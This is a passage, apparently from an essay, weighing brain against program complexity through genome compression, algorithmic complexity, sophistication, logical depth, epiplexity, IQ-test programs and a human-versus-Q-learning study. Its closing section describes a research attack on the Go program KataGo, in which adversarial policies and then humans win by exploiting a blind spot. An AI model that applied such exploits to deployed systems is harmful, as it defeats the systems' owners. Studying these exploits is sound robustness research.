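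With a language model, the gap shrinks to a tiny fraction of that. An adult has about a hundred synapses for every parameter in Kimi K2. If each synapse stores 4.7 bits and each parameter 2 to 3.6, the brain's synaptic strengths contain roughly 130 to 240 times as much information as the model's weights. Including the brain's wiring and varying the assumptions gives ratios from 60 to nearly 2,000. The model's weights also can't be compressed to its training code, as AlphaZero's can, because a program that regenerated them would need the training text, which is larger than the weights. A few hundredfold gap is still large, but developers could close it just by building bigger networks, so premise 3 depends on how large a network anyone has built.

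The order reverses when the human genome is compared with a trained model. Even at the lower estimate of 250 GB, the model contains over 300 times as much information as the whole genome, so a newborn described by its DNA is simpler than a language model. When an adult is compared with the trained model, only the 300 MB estimate of a person's intelligence reverses the order, and it would make the model about 800 to 1,500 times larger.

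The reply about chess also compares a whole brain with a program that plays one game. A fairer test would count only what Kasparov knew about chess, which nobody has measured. McDermott's imaginary grandmaster, who compares the board with 10,000 positions he has studied, suggests the scale. A position takes at most 32 bytes to store, at four bits for each of the 64 squares, so all 10,000 fit into 320 KB, less than Stockfish's source code. This leaves out whatever does the comparing, and real players know much more about a position than where the pieces stand. Still, a champion's knowledge of chess may be no larger than a strong engine's, and most of the brain's hundreds of terabytes may have nothing to do with the game.

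### Hanson and Smigrodzki on AlphaGo and the cortex

In March 2016, within two weeks of AlphaGo's victory, Robin Hanson and Rafal Smigrodzki argued on the Extropy mailing list about whether the brain's nominal size is a good guide to how hard it would be to match. *sciam blog article* (Smigrodzki, 2016) quotes Hanson, who pointed out that even 100 MB of code can contain a great deal of complexity, and that tangled object code without documentation could take a very long time to understand.

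According to Smigrodzki, the midbrain and the structures below it are tangled and hard-wired by the genes, while the cortex is highly modular and probably runs one fairly uniform algorithm. He thought the hard-wired parts might well need more genetic information than the much larger cortex. Most of an adult cortex's complexity would then come from learning. Similarly, he expected a compact description of AlphaGo's algorithm to be many times shorter than a description of the program after millions of games.

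The table supports him on AlphaGo's successor. In description length, AlphaZero's network is about 1,800 times the size of a compact learner.

Hanson accepted that parts making up most of the brain's volume may be simple, but said the rest might not be, and that people could need a long time to build a substitute for a small but complicated part. Smigrodzki answered that the genetically complicated parts aren't what makes people smart. He wrote that they manage the gut and similar functions and don't "recognize images and perform rocket science". He added that the step from chimpanzee to human intelligence took much less than 9 MB of genetic code, and guessed that 9 KB might be enough.

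The guess isn't based on a calculation, and both numbers measure only a change to a chimpanzee's genome, so they leave out everything the two species share. Even 9 MB is a problem for premise 4, because it is little more than 1% of the genome yet would separate two species that most people consider very far apart in intelligence. A defender of the premise could reply that adults differ by much more than their genomes do, since humans also absorb a language and a culture. On that view, learned content is the important part of complexity, and trained networks have learned content too.

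Hanson then asked for evidence that a good model of the cortex would be enough for a machine to do most jobs as well as people. Smigrodzki offered five kinds: the effects of brain damage, recordings of brain activity, comparisons of primate brains, genetics, and the history of AI. Damage to the cortex can remove a specific ability such as arithmetic, while small injuries to the brainstem can destroy movement or sensation and leave higher functions intact. According to Smigrodzki, large injuries to the cerebellum impair thinking in adults, but people born without one show no significant impairment. He infers that the cortex can adapt. A large enough injury to the brainstem does end consciousness, which he compares to cutting off AlphaGo's power supply.

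This is decent evidence about where in the brain intelligent behaviour takes place. It is weaker evidence about how many bits that behaviour requires, because a uniform sheet of cortex and an intricate one could fail in the same way when injured.

According to Open Philanthropy's (2016) notes on a conversation with Hanson that April, he understands the brain's complexity as the number of different types of tasks it performs. On this view, no small set of insights would produce a machine that could do them all. Open Philanthropy thought it more plausible that a few insights might let an AI learn very quickly how to improve in many areas, so that the finished system would be complicated but the algorithms that produced it would not. Language models developed since then partly fit this description. Given enough text and computation, a core algorithm that fits into 1,000 lines of code produces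 weights that can translate, write programs and answer questions about law.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

A genome so much smaller than a brain can't list the brain's connections. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Some animals, such as the worm *C. elegans*, don't have it. The worm has 302 neurons, and a table recording whether each one connects to each of the others takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million. The human genome is about thirty times larger than the worm's, but a list of the connections in the human cortex would be roughly 100,000 to a million times larger than the human genome.

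A genome can encode wiring rules instead of listing every connection. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. But such rules produce repetitive patterns, and it isn't obvious how they could give a newborn spider the ability to spin a web. Shuvaev and colleagues therefore tested whether a short description can generate a network that performs a task before any training of its own.

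They used a large artificial network to do the task and a small one to represent the genome. Every neuron in the large network had a binary label. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network returned the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate all the large network's weights one at a time. The team trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, replaced the large network's weights with the small one's outputs, and repeated the cycle.

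On handwritten digits, the large network, with about 600,000 weights, reached 98% accuracy after ordinary training. A small network with about 2,000 parameters, 322 times fewer, generated weights for the large network that scored 94% with no further training. At 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was 79%, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had captured both the general mix of values and where each weight belonged.

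| Task | Compression | Score before further training | Score of the fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with 3.3 million weights that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill when compressed about 3,500-fold. A network that learned to make a simulated cheetah run was harder to compress, and the main results for it used only 4.9-fold compression.

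So the number of weights can overstate the information a skill requires by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The count of 100 trillion synapses may be an overstatement for the same reason. Shuvaev and colleagues also cite pruning, a standard technique that can remove 90% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. If most of the detail in a brain is also dispensable, the few hundredfold gap between an adult and a language model could be much smaller or much larger when only necessary information is counted, depending on which has the larger share of dispensable detail.

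The experiments fall well short of the human case. They achieved 3,500-fold compression on small tasks, while the gap between genome and cortex is 100,000-fold or more. In principle the method scales well, because the labels grow by only one binary digit each time the number of neurons doubles, so 34 digits are enough for 10 billion neurons. A small genome could therefore specify a cortex-sized network of some kind, but specifying a useful one is harder.

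Compression sometimes helped the networks adapt. A network compressed on the photographs was as good a starting point for learning to read house numbers as the uncompressed one, although the team carried over 92 times fewer parameters. When they carried over only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed one. The cheetahs controlled by compressed networks ran normally, while many of the others learned to tumble or slide along on their backs. The compressed ones also adjusted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half. But a network compressed on handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started from random weights.

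## Whether complexity can be compared between a brain and a program

Premise 2 assumes that the complexity of a brain and a program can be measured on one scale. A genome, a list of synapses and a piece of code can all be stored as bytes, but their file sizes are hard to compare because a cell reads DNA and a computer reads code, which are different languages. Some of the bytes may also record only chance, and file size doesn't measure how long anything takes to run.

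### The cell as reference machine

Kurzweil's 25 MB estimate for the brain and the 50 KB figure for an AlphaZero-style learner measure description length in different languages, the cell's and a programming language. Under the invariance theorem, changing languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter between them. That constant could be larger than the difference between the two figures.

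In a language with a one-letter command for "human brain", the brain would have lower algorithmic complexity than any chess program. An egg cell's machinery is closer to such a language than any computer is, because it evolved to build animals.

The usual reply is that the constant matters little when the message is complex. Parisi's *Complexity and Intelligence* compares two conversations. A brief one about snow conditions for a dog sled trip will be much shorter in some languages than in others. A proof of Fermat's last theorem from elementary arithmetic would take years in any language, and the speakers would invent the vocabulary they needed along the way. If a brain is more like the proof, the choice of language hardly affects its complexity.

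How far this helps depends on the two interpreters. One interpreter would let a computer read DNA by simulating an egg cell and its chemistry. This interpreter could be fairly short if running time doesn't matter. Yudkowsky guessed that the laws of physics can be specified in about 500 bits. A list of the amounts of 20,000 proteins, at 20 bits each, would add 50 KB, and a record of where everything is in the cell would add more.

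The other interpreter is a set of molecules that works as a general-purpose computer. *Compression is Comprehension* (Zenil, 2019) reports that Turing's original abstract design for such a computer needed at least 18 internal states, but that Stephen Wolfram later found a universal machine with only ten entries in its table of rules. Each entry is a choice among 20 possibilities, so the table takes about 43 bits, though describing a version built out of molecules would take many more.

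This second interpreter matters more for premise 3. Suppose a newborn's brain had a 50 KB description on a computer. A genome could use the same description by building the computer first, so the brain's complexity in the cell's language would be at most 50 KB plus the length of the interpreter. If that interpreter is short, a brain that is truly complex for a cell must also be complex for a computer. But nobody knows whether the brain is complex for a cell, because the genome's length is only an upper bound and evolution had no reason to look for the shortest genome. The looseness of this bound may be a bigger problem than the constant.

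If programmers wrote a simulation that grew the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* from its genome, the program's length without the genome would be an upper bound on the constant for the first interpreter. They could then run the same program on a fly's genome. If it worked unchanged, it would be a real interpreter, since the constant can't depend on the message, which here is the genome. If every new species needed megabytes of extra code, some of the information about each animal would have to come from outside its DNA.

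Until someone does this, comparisons between a genome and a learning program are unreliable. The comparison between an adult brain and a Go network is safer, because only an interpreter of many terabytes could close that gap. Nobody could compute an embryo atom by atom, so a usable simulation would also need shortcuts, which might take far more bits to describe than the laws of physics. So the constant may be small only if running time is ignored.

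### Structure and noise

A record of coin tosses has the highest possible complexity but no ability. Sophistication, a measure that the computer scientist Moshe Koppel developed with Henri Atlan, could keep such noise out of the comparison. It divides the shortest description of a string into a part that specifies a pattern and a part that picks out one instance of that pattern, and counts only the first. Koppel says in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication* that sophistication formalises the amount of planning that went into the string.

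In one common version, the pattern is a set S of strings, and the sophistication of x is

min { K(S) : x is in S and K(x | S) ≥ log₂|S| − c },

where |S| is the number of strings in the set and c is a small allowance. The second condition makes x a typical member. Even for someone who already has S, specifying x takes about as many bits as specifying a member chosen at random.

| String of a million bits | Complexity | Simplest set in which it is typical | Sophistication |
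|---|---|---|---|
| All 1s | Very low | The set that contains only this string | Very low |
| Half a million coin tosses, each written twice | About 500,000 bits | All strings made of doubled bits | Very low |
| A million coin tosses | About 1,000,000 bits | All strings of a million bits | Very low |

The measure would leave out the random events in growth that make each of Myers's neurons unique, as well as whatever remains of a trained network's random starting weights. The brain's total might then be far smaller than hundreds of terabytes, and the defender would have a figure that adding random bits couldn't raise.

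But sophistication also leaves out arbitrary facts that people need to know. No rule explains why "dog" means a dog, so a typical set would contain minds with other words for it, and the word itself would fall in the part of the description that sophistication doesn't count. The same is true of telephone numbers, irregular verbs and many historical facts. Much of the irregular information that Salo attributes to chess players could also count as noise, because sophistication can't distinguish a true but arbitrary fact from a random string.

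It is also hard to find anything with high sophistication. Plus Magazine's *Information is sophistication* describes the few known examples as highly contrived products of esoteric logical arguments. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difficulty with a theorem of Chaitin's. Any fixed system of axioms has a limit, and no proof in that system can show that a particular string's complexity exceeds it. A string can't be much more sophisticated than it is complex, so the limit applies to sophistication too, and no one could prove that a brain was highly sophisticated even if it was. The limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models store terabytes.

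### Perfect chess in a few hundred bytes

Chess provides the clearest case of a short program with great skill. Score a finished game as 1 if the player to move has won, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For any unfinished position p, let

value(p) = the largest of −value(q), over all positions q that one legal move can reach.

The rule has a minus sign because the opponent moves next. A program plays perfectly if it applies this rule until every line reaches the end of the game and then picks the move with the best value. Unlike Deep Blue, it needs no formula for judging unfinished positions. Ernst Zermelo's theorem guarantees that perfect play has a definite outcome: either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw.

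According to Finzi and colleagues, the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the search for perfect moves adds only a few lines. A program that always makes the first legal move it finds also needs the rules, so perfect chess has barely more algorithmic complexity than terrible chess. It probably has far less than Kasparov's chess, because a complete table of the moves he would make includes his preferences and mistakes, which no short program is likely to generate. If the reply about the brain relies on algorithmic complexity alone, it implies that Kasparov ranks above a player who never makes a mistake.

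A perfect chess player that searches every possible game can't exist in practice, because its first move would take too long to compute. *A new metric for evaluating the performance and complexity of computer programs* (2025) gives an upper bound of 132^4851 on the number of possible games, a number with more than 10,000 digits. Because this number is fixed, the paper notes, the search technically runs in constant time, so the usual classes of running time don't reveal the problem. Storing the values of recurring positions would save a huge amount of work, but there would still be far too many positions. The search could be stopped early, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit "a very poor player".

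The opposite extreme is a table that stores the best move for every position. It answers at once but takes up an impossible amount of space. In *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015) work out what a table of stored answers would need to pass the Turing test. It would have to cover whole conversations, not just single sentences, so that the machine could answer a question about what the judge had asked first. Such a table wouldn't fit into the observable universe. They conclude that the test makes sense only with limits on space and time.

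The chess table and the search program have almost the same algorithmic complexity, as do the multiplication table and the general procedure for multiplying. We therefore can't use algorithmic complexity to distinguish between a player that needs no time, one that needs practically forever, and a practical player that stores some knowledge and does some searching.

### Logical depth and Parisi's lion

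Logical depth measures the running time of a shortest or nearly shortest program, which K does not. The table of perfect chess moves has low complexity and great depth. Parisi finds the same trade-off between information and calculation in science. A chemist can use valence rules and a table of electronegativities to predict how elements combine, which takes more information but little calculation. Quantum mechanics gives the same kind of answer from a few formulae and a great deal of calculation.

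Parisi also uses the two quantities to define intelligence. His learning machine has M switches, and each setting of the switches makes it follow one rule for answering yes or no to every possible input. The machine's propensity for a rule is the share of the 2^M settings that produce that rule. With three switches there are eight settings, and if four of them produce "always say yes", the propensity for that rule is one half. Following earlier work by Carnevali and Patarnello, Parisi assumes that a machine learns a rule more easily when its propensity for that rule is high.

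The most intelligent machine, by definition, is a universal computer with unlimited time whose switches are the bits of its program. Its propensity for a rule R is roughly 2^(−K(R)), so it favours simple rules however long they take to carry out. Any other machine A gets the score

−d(A, I) / S(A),

where I is the ideal machine, d measures how much the two machines' propensities differ, and S(A) is the entropy of A's propensities, which measures how widely they are spread. The best possible score is 0. K here belongs to the rules, and a machine gains nothing from being complex itself.

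Parisi explains that animals fall far short of this ideal because they have to act quickly. A machine that answers quickly probably can't follow many rules of low complexity and high depth, so he suggests that the definition suits "disembodied entities" with unlimited time. Someone who meets a lion has to decide at once, and evolution favors a less intelligent animal that survives over a more intelligent one that dies. The brain should therefore have rules that are longer than the shortest possible ones but much quicker to use.

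Very short programs may also be hard to adapt. Parisi thinks it quite possible that the shortest program for pronouncing Italian has a completely different structure from the shortest one for Spanish, although the languages are similar. A program that can be extended to new languages without much change to its core would probably be longer. He similarly contrasts insects, whose nervous systems probably use very few neurons, with mammals, whose brains are more adaptable.

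This gives defenders of the brain a better argument than the one about chess. Extra bits can make a system faster and more flexible, so a complex brain may be able to do things that no simple system could do in time. The relevant measure is then the length of the shortest program that works within a time limit. Trained game programs also use extra length to save time, and nobody knows whether the brain uses its bits more effectively.

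Combining depth with sophistication doesn't solve the problem. Koppel shows that the two measures are equivalent for infinite strings, after a suitable conversion. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2017) gives the conversion for finite strings. Let B(k) be the longest running time of any k-bit program that eventually stops. Then a string with sophistication k has depth B(k), apart from small corrections.

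B grows faster than any function a program can compute. A line of Python that counts to 10^120 is about 30 characters long, so B exceeds 10^120 at a program length of 240 bits. By the estimate that Hibbard cites, the universe has performed no more than 10^120 operations. Anything in it, whether a brain or a chess program, should therefore almost certainly have a sophistication of at most a few hundred bits. With no limit on computing time, structure can still be distinguished from noise, but almost nothing counts as structure.

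### Weights that a short program can regenerate

The problem of time takes another form in AlphaZero's training. Anyone with enough computing time could in principle regenerate its 92 MB of weights for Go from the short training code, the rules of the game and a seed (the starting value for its random numbers). Almost all of the file is therefore redundant in the strict sense.

An exact copy might also require a long record of chance events in the hardware, such as the order in which results arrived from many processors, but that record would not make the copy more skilled.

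Nobody could regenerate an adult brain this way from its genome and a seed, because the brain also contains traces of what the person has seen, heard and read. Language models and AlphaGo are similar, since they learned from human text and human games.

That difference between Kasparov's brain and AlphaZero's network concerns where their information came from, and it doesn't show that Kasparov knows more about chess. The rules determine whether a move is the best one in a given position, whether Kasparov or the network is choosing. His memories of particular opponents, his mistaken beliefs and the selection of positions he happens to have studied do add bits. His opening knowledge also came from books and coaches, but a sufficiently long computation could have produced the sound part of it without them.

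### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues think it is clearly wrong to say AlphaZero learned almost nothing, although algorithmic complexity and Claude Shannon's information theory both seem to imply this. They blame the assumption that whoever receives the information has unlimited computing power. Their alternative, epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data.

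The observer looks for a program P that runs within a time limit T and assigns a probability to every possible dataset. The best one minimises

length of P + expected value of log₂(1 / P(X)),

where X is the data. The second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data for someone who already has P. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, and the remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that looks random to this observer.

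An invented example shows how the time limit changes the result.

| Program | Length | Bits it leaves unexplained | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude guess | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | A second |
| Detailed model | 3,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | An hour |
| Exact simulation | 400 | 0 | 400 | A century |

An observer who has only a day will choose the detailed model, so the epiplexity is 3,000 bits. If the observer has a century, they will choose the simulation, and the epiplexity falls to 400 bits. Similarly, in chess, exhaustive search is a short program that takes too long to run, while a trained network is a longer program that runs fast enough for a player to use.

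The measure also handles noise. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum entropy for any observer whose computing time grows only polynomially with the length of the data. The same output has low algorithmic complexity, however, because a short program generates it.

They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Those three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule. They trained neural networks to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted everything and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from random bits. Under rule 54, they kept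 improving with more training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are eight bits long, but they gave the networks very different amounts to learn.

In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the final state directly and others wrote out the intermediate states. With little computing power, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity at first rose as computing power increased. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The team thinks these networks had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly, so a shorter program was good enough once more computing power was available.

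Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero in the same terms. The rules and the training algorithm are short, and the computation produces the information in the network's tens of millions of parameters. This is an interpretation, since they didn't measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero's games or weights.

Their own chess experiment used human games from the website Lichess. One version of the data gave each game's moves followed by the final position, and the other gave the final position first. Both versions have practically the same algorithmic complexity, because a short program can convert one into the other. But working out the final position from the moves is easy, while recovering the moves from the final position is much harder. The team trained networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters on up to about 5 billion characters. The version with the final position first had higher entropy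 and higher epiplexity, though the difference disappeared at small computing budgets.

The team then gave a 10-million-parameter network from each group 50,000 examples of a new task. On difficult chess puzzles, the two networks were similarly accurate. When the task was to sort positions into nine classes by which side was ahead and by how much, the network that had seen the final position first was clearly more accurate, presumably because it had learned more about what a position contains. This is modest evidence that epiplexity tracks useful knowledge, since the team tested only two tasks and found a benefit in one. Finzi and colleagues say that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure regardless of its content.

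Estimates of epiplexity are also rough. The simpler method is to train a network and add up how far its prediction error at each stage exceeded the final error. A more rigorous method, which describes the network through a series of synthetic training examples, usually gives a figure several times smaller. The two methods often rank datasets in a similar order, but comparing a brain with a program would require more than a similar ranking.

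Using epiplexity for this comparison would also require an agreed observer. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the observer receives the simulator's code. AlphaZero's code would greatly help someone with time to repeat the training, but it would be little help to someone who had to move within three minutes. Epiplexity therefore counts what AlphaZero learned, but the amount depends on the time limit and on what the observer already knows. No one has measured epiplexity for a brain, or settled what data the comparison with Kasparov would use.

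### How random can people be?

Gauvrit, Zenil and colleagues (2017) applied algorithmic complexity directly to people. *Human behavioral complexity peaks at age 25* reports their tests of 3,429 volunteers aged 4 to 91, recruited through social networks, radio broadcasts and journals. Each volunteer did five short tasks online.

| Task | What people produced |
|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 12 heads or tails that would look random to somebody else |
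| Guessing a card | 10 guesses among five kinds of card |
| Rolling a die | 10 numbers from 1 to 6, as random as possible |
| Pointing to circles | 10 choices among nine circles |
| Filling a grid | A random-looking pattern of black and white in a 3 × 3 grid |

Ordinary compressors are useless on such short strings. The team instead relied on earlier work that had run huge numbers of very small programs and recorded how often each string came out. A string that many small programs produce is probably simple, and its estimated complexity is

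−log₂(share of the outputs that are this string).

The researchers adjusted the scores so that 0 was the average for all possible strings of the same kind.

Average complexity rose through childhood, peaked at around 25, declined slowly until about 60 and then fell faster. Between 25 and 60, older participants took longer than younger ones to produce strings of nearly the same complexity. Gauvrit and colleagues think the tasks draw on attention, working memory and the ability to suppress habits, along with a sense of what randomness looks like. But age explained only about 2% of the differences in complexity between people, and scores on the grid task were almost unrelated to scores on the other four. Each age group was also made up of different people, so the curve doesn't show how any one person changes with age.

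The scores measure the strings, not the program in the mind that produced them. Twelve bits are enough to specify any of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 coin tosses. The team set the scale so that a fair coin, which has no mind, would score 0 on average. People may even outscore a coin. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* found higher values for human sequences than for truly random ones on this kind of measure, apparently because short strings of high complexity usually contain every symbol about equally often, which chance doesn't guarantee.

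If the score measured the complexity of a whole mind, the age curve would also be strange. People keep learning words, faces and facts long after 25, so the shortest description of what they know should keep growing for decades. A falling score makes more sense as a decline in performance on a demanding task that is graded by algorithmic complexity.

Longer strings wouldn't reveal much more about the brain's own complexity. *The role of the working memory storage component in a random-like series* notes that experimental estimates of algorithmic complexity exist only for strings of up to 12 items. Its participants produced series of more than 100 items, so the study averaged the estimates for chunks of 11. A method for longer strings gave most people values close to the maximum and hardly distinguished between them.

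## What experiments show when program size and test score come apart

Nobody can measure the brain's complexity well enough to test premise 4 directly, but some experiments test it indirectly. If far higher complexity means far higher intelligence, a very short program should do much worse than people on any good test of intelligence. If such a program does just as well, either the premise or the test is flawed, and the details of the experiment usually help show which.

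### An average IQ from 960 lines of Perl

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a Perl program of about 960 lines. The program took twelve IQ tests and scored 96 on average, close to the human average of about 100.

The program looks for keywords that identify the type of question. "What" and "sequence", for example, suggest a series to continue. It then tries a short list of standard patterns, such as a constant difference, a constant ratio, or the Fibonacci rule, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One of the harder series it can handle is 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each number is the sum of the previous two plus 2, so the answer is 32. Other questions ask for letters that finish one word and start another, as in "wi..nt". The program searches a stored list of words until it finds letters that fit, such as "de", which makes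 "wide" and "dent".

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, add that the list had 25,143 words and that the program was an undergraduate project, a quarter of a semester's work. At eight bytes a word, the list takes up about 200 KB, perhaps five times as much as the code.

Sanghi and Dowe gave the program a good deal of help. They retyped most of the questions in a format it could read, so "wi..nt" became "2-wi-nt". The program had no method for several common question types, including picture and odd-one-out questions. For those, they gave it the score that guessing would earn on average, such as a quarter of a point when there were four options.

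| Test | Program's score | Stated human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 | 100 |
| Eight tests by Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 (mean 105.5) | 90–110 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test from Norway | 60 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |

The average of 96 depends heavily on Eysenck, who supplied eight of the twelve tests. If the five sources are weighted equally, the average drops to 83. Sanghi and Dowe report that the program did well on tests that relied on mathematics, patterns and logic, and badly on those that required general knowledge and language.

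Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were answering the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who in 2011 had challenged computer scientists to give their machines IQ tests. They explain that the Perl program was meant to show that IQ tests don't work for machines, not to look intelligent. Psychologists trust a type of question if people who do well on it also do well on others, but that correlation holds for people, and there is no comparable population of machines to check it on. Continuing a series is a good sign of general ability in a person, but it is easy to program. Reading distorted letters on a website was hard for computers at the time, though it indicates very little about a person's ability.

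This is a problem for anyone who wants to rate machines using tests designed for people, and it also affects tests with a mathematical basis. Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which grades letter sequences by complexity, was supposed to be free of human bias. But Dowe and Hernández-Orallo write that the Perl program solved some of its high-complexity items and could score slightly better than people overall. They compare the result's effect on the research plan to "a fatal torpedo".

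A defender of the brain can welcome these results. The program is tiny and obviously less intelligent than an average adult, so its complexity is a better guide to its intelligence than its IQ is. But its scores of 59 and 60 also show that it can do very little, as would a conversation with it, so nobody needs to know the program's length to find this out. A longer word list would make the program more complex and might gain it a few points, but it would still be almost as narrow.

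Defenders of task performance reply that the tests should cover more kinds of problem. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2017), in *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, surveyed about thirty programs that take intelligence tests and found that very few could handle more than one kind. They recommend using many kinds of problem, with software that generates new examples of each. But they warn that a developer could still use the "big switch approach", in which a small program recognises the type of problem and passes it to one of many specialised solvers. The developer could keep adding solvers to cover more types, but each would make the program longer, so its complexity would rise with its breadth, much as Minsky thought it does in a mind.

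### Twenty people and a table of numbers

Sequences don't react to the test-taker's actions, so the next attempt used small interactive worlds. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) built a simplified test based on the principles of universal intelligence and gave it to people and a simple learning algorithm.

The player occupies one cell on a board of three to nine cells. Each action moves the player to another cell or leaves them in place. Two other figures, called Good and Evil, move around the same board, and each repeats a fixed sequence of actions, such as 2, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, throughout the exercise. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The player can see everything on the board but isn't told which figure is which. Moving at random gives an expected average reward of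 0. The player can do better by working out where Good will go next.

Each test had seven exercises, one for each number of cells, with 20 steps in the smallest and 80 in the largest. The team generated 20 such tests at random and gave each to one person and to the algorithm. The people were PhD students and staff from a university department. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so that they couldn't guess which figure to avoid from a symbol like a skull and crossbones.

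The algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. The entry is an estimate of the reward to come. After each step the algorithm adjusts it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × (best entry for the next situation) − Q(s, a) ],

where r is the reward just received, α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose an entry stands at 2, the reward is 1, and the best entry for the next situation is also 2. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.35, the values that the team used, the target is 1.7 and the entry falls to 1.985. That is all the learning there is, and a programmer can write it in a few lines.

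People averaged 0.237 per step and Q-learning 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506), but with only 20 people, that doesn't show the two are equal. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval from an advantage of about 0.05 for people to one of about 0.09 for Q-learning. The experiment therefore doesn't establish which was better, but it makes a large human advantage on this test unlikely.

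The algorithm had far more preparation than the people. To choose α and γ, the team tried 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, with episodes of 10,000 steps in random worlds. That comes to four billion steps of practice, while a person got 350 steps in total. This preparation adds very little algorithmic complexity, because picking one of 400 settings takes less than 9 bits, but a comparison that counts experience would have to include it. The people did have the advantage that they could remember earlier exercises, while the algorithm started each one afresh.

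Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also tested whether more complex worlds were harder. They compressed the sequence that Good and Evil followed and used the compressed length to estimate complexity. Rewards fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.257 for people and −0.444 for Q-learning. Complexity accounted for about 7% of the variation in people's results and 20% in the algorithm's. This is weak support for grading tasks by complexity, and the estimates are crude because ordinary compressors work badly on such short strings.

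The team concluded that the test was not general enough, because Q-learning tied with university staff on it and they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent. On its own this reasoning would be circular, since it uses the expected answer to judge the test, and a defender of premise 4 could dismiss any awkward result in the same way. But the team also pointed out that Good and Evil never react to the player, that there is nobody to cooperate or compete with, and that little learned in one exercise helps in the next. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, a later paper from the same group by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, adds that the worlds contained no noise and were small enough for Q-learning's table to cover. Researchers can test each of these points by building worlds that have the missing feature and seeing whether people then outscore Q-learning.

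The result is most damaging to universal intelligence, because that measure gives most of its weight to simple worlds. The later paper objects to this weighting. If problems come up in proportion to their weight, the simplest ones appear again and again. It is also doubtful that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well on all of them. Legg and Hutter could consistently accept the tie, since they had already suggested that the brain might not score very high on their scale. But "universal intelligence" would then measure something other than what most people want to compare.

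Learning efficiency is a little better as a measure. The person and the algorithm got the same number of steps in each exercise and earned about the same reward, so a naive version of the measure would also rate them equal. Chollet's formula would rate both low, because a repeating sequence needs almost no generalisation beyond what the player has already seen.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

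Critics have challenged every step of the argument about the brain except the first, that a program plays Go better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) give a reason to qualify even that step. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero does.

Researchers trained an attacking program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but it had no access to the weights and could only make legal moves. The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and this attacker lost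 all of its next 1,000 games.

So the researchers trained another attacker, which leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it all. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often falls only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best humans, but it loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

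People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, then played a top-ranked KataGo bot online without a computer's help and won more than 90% of the time. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy.

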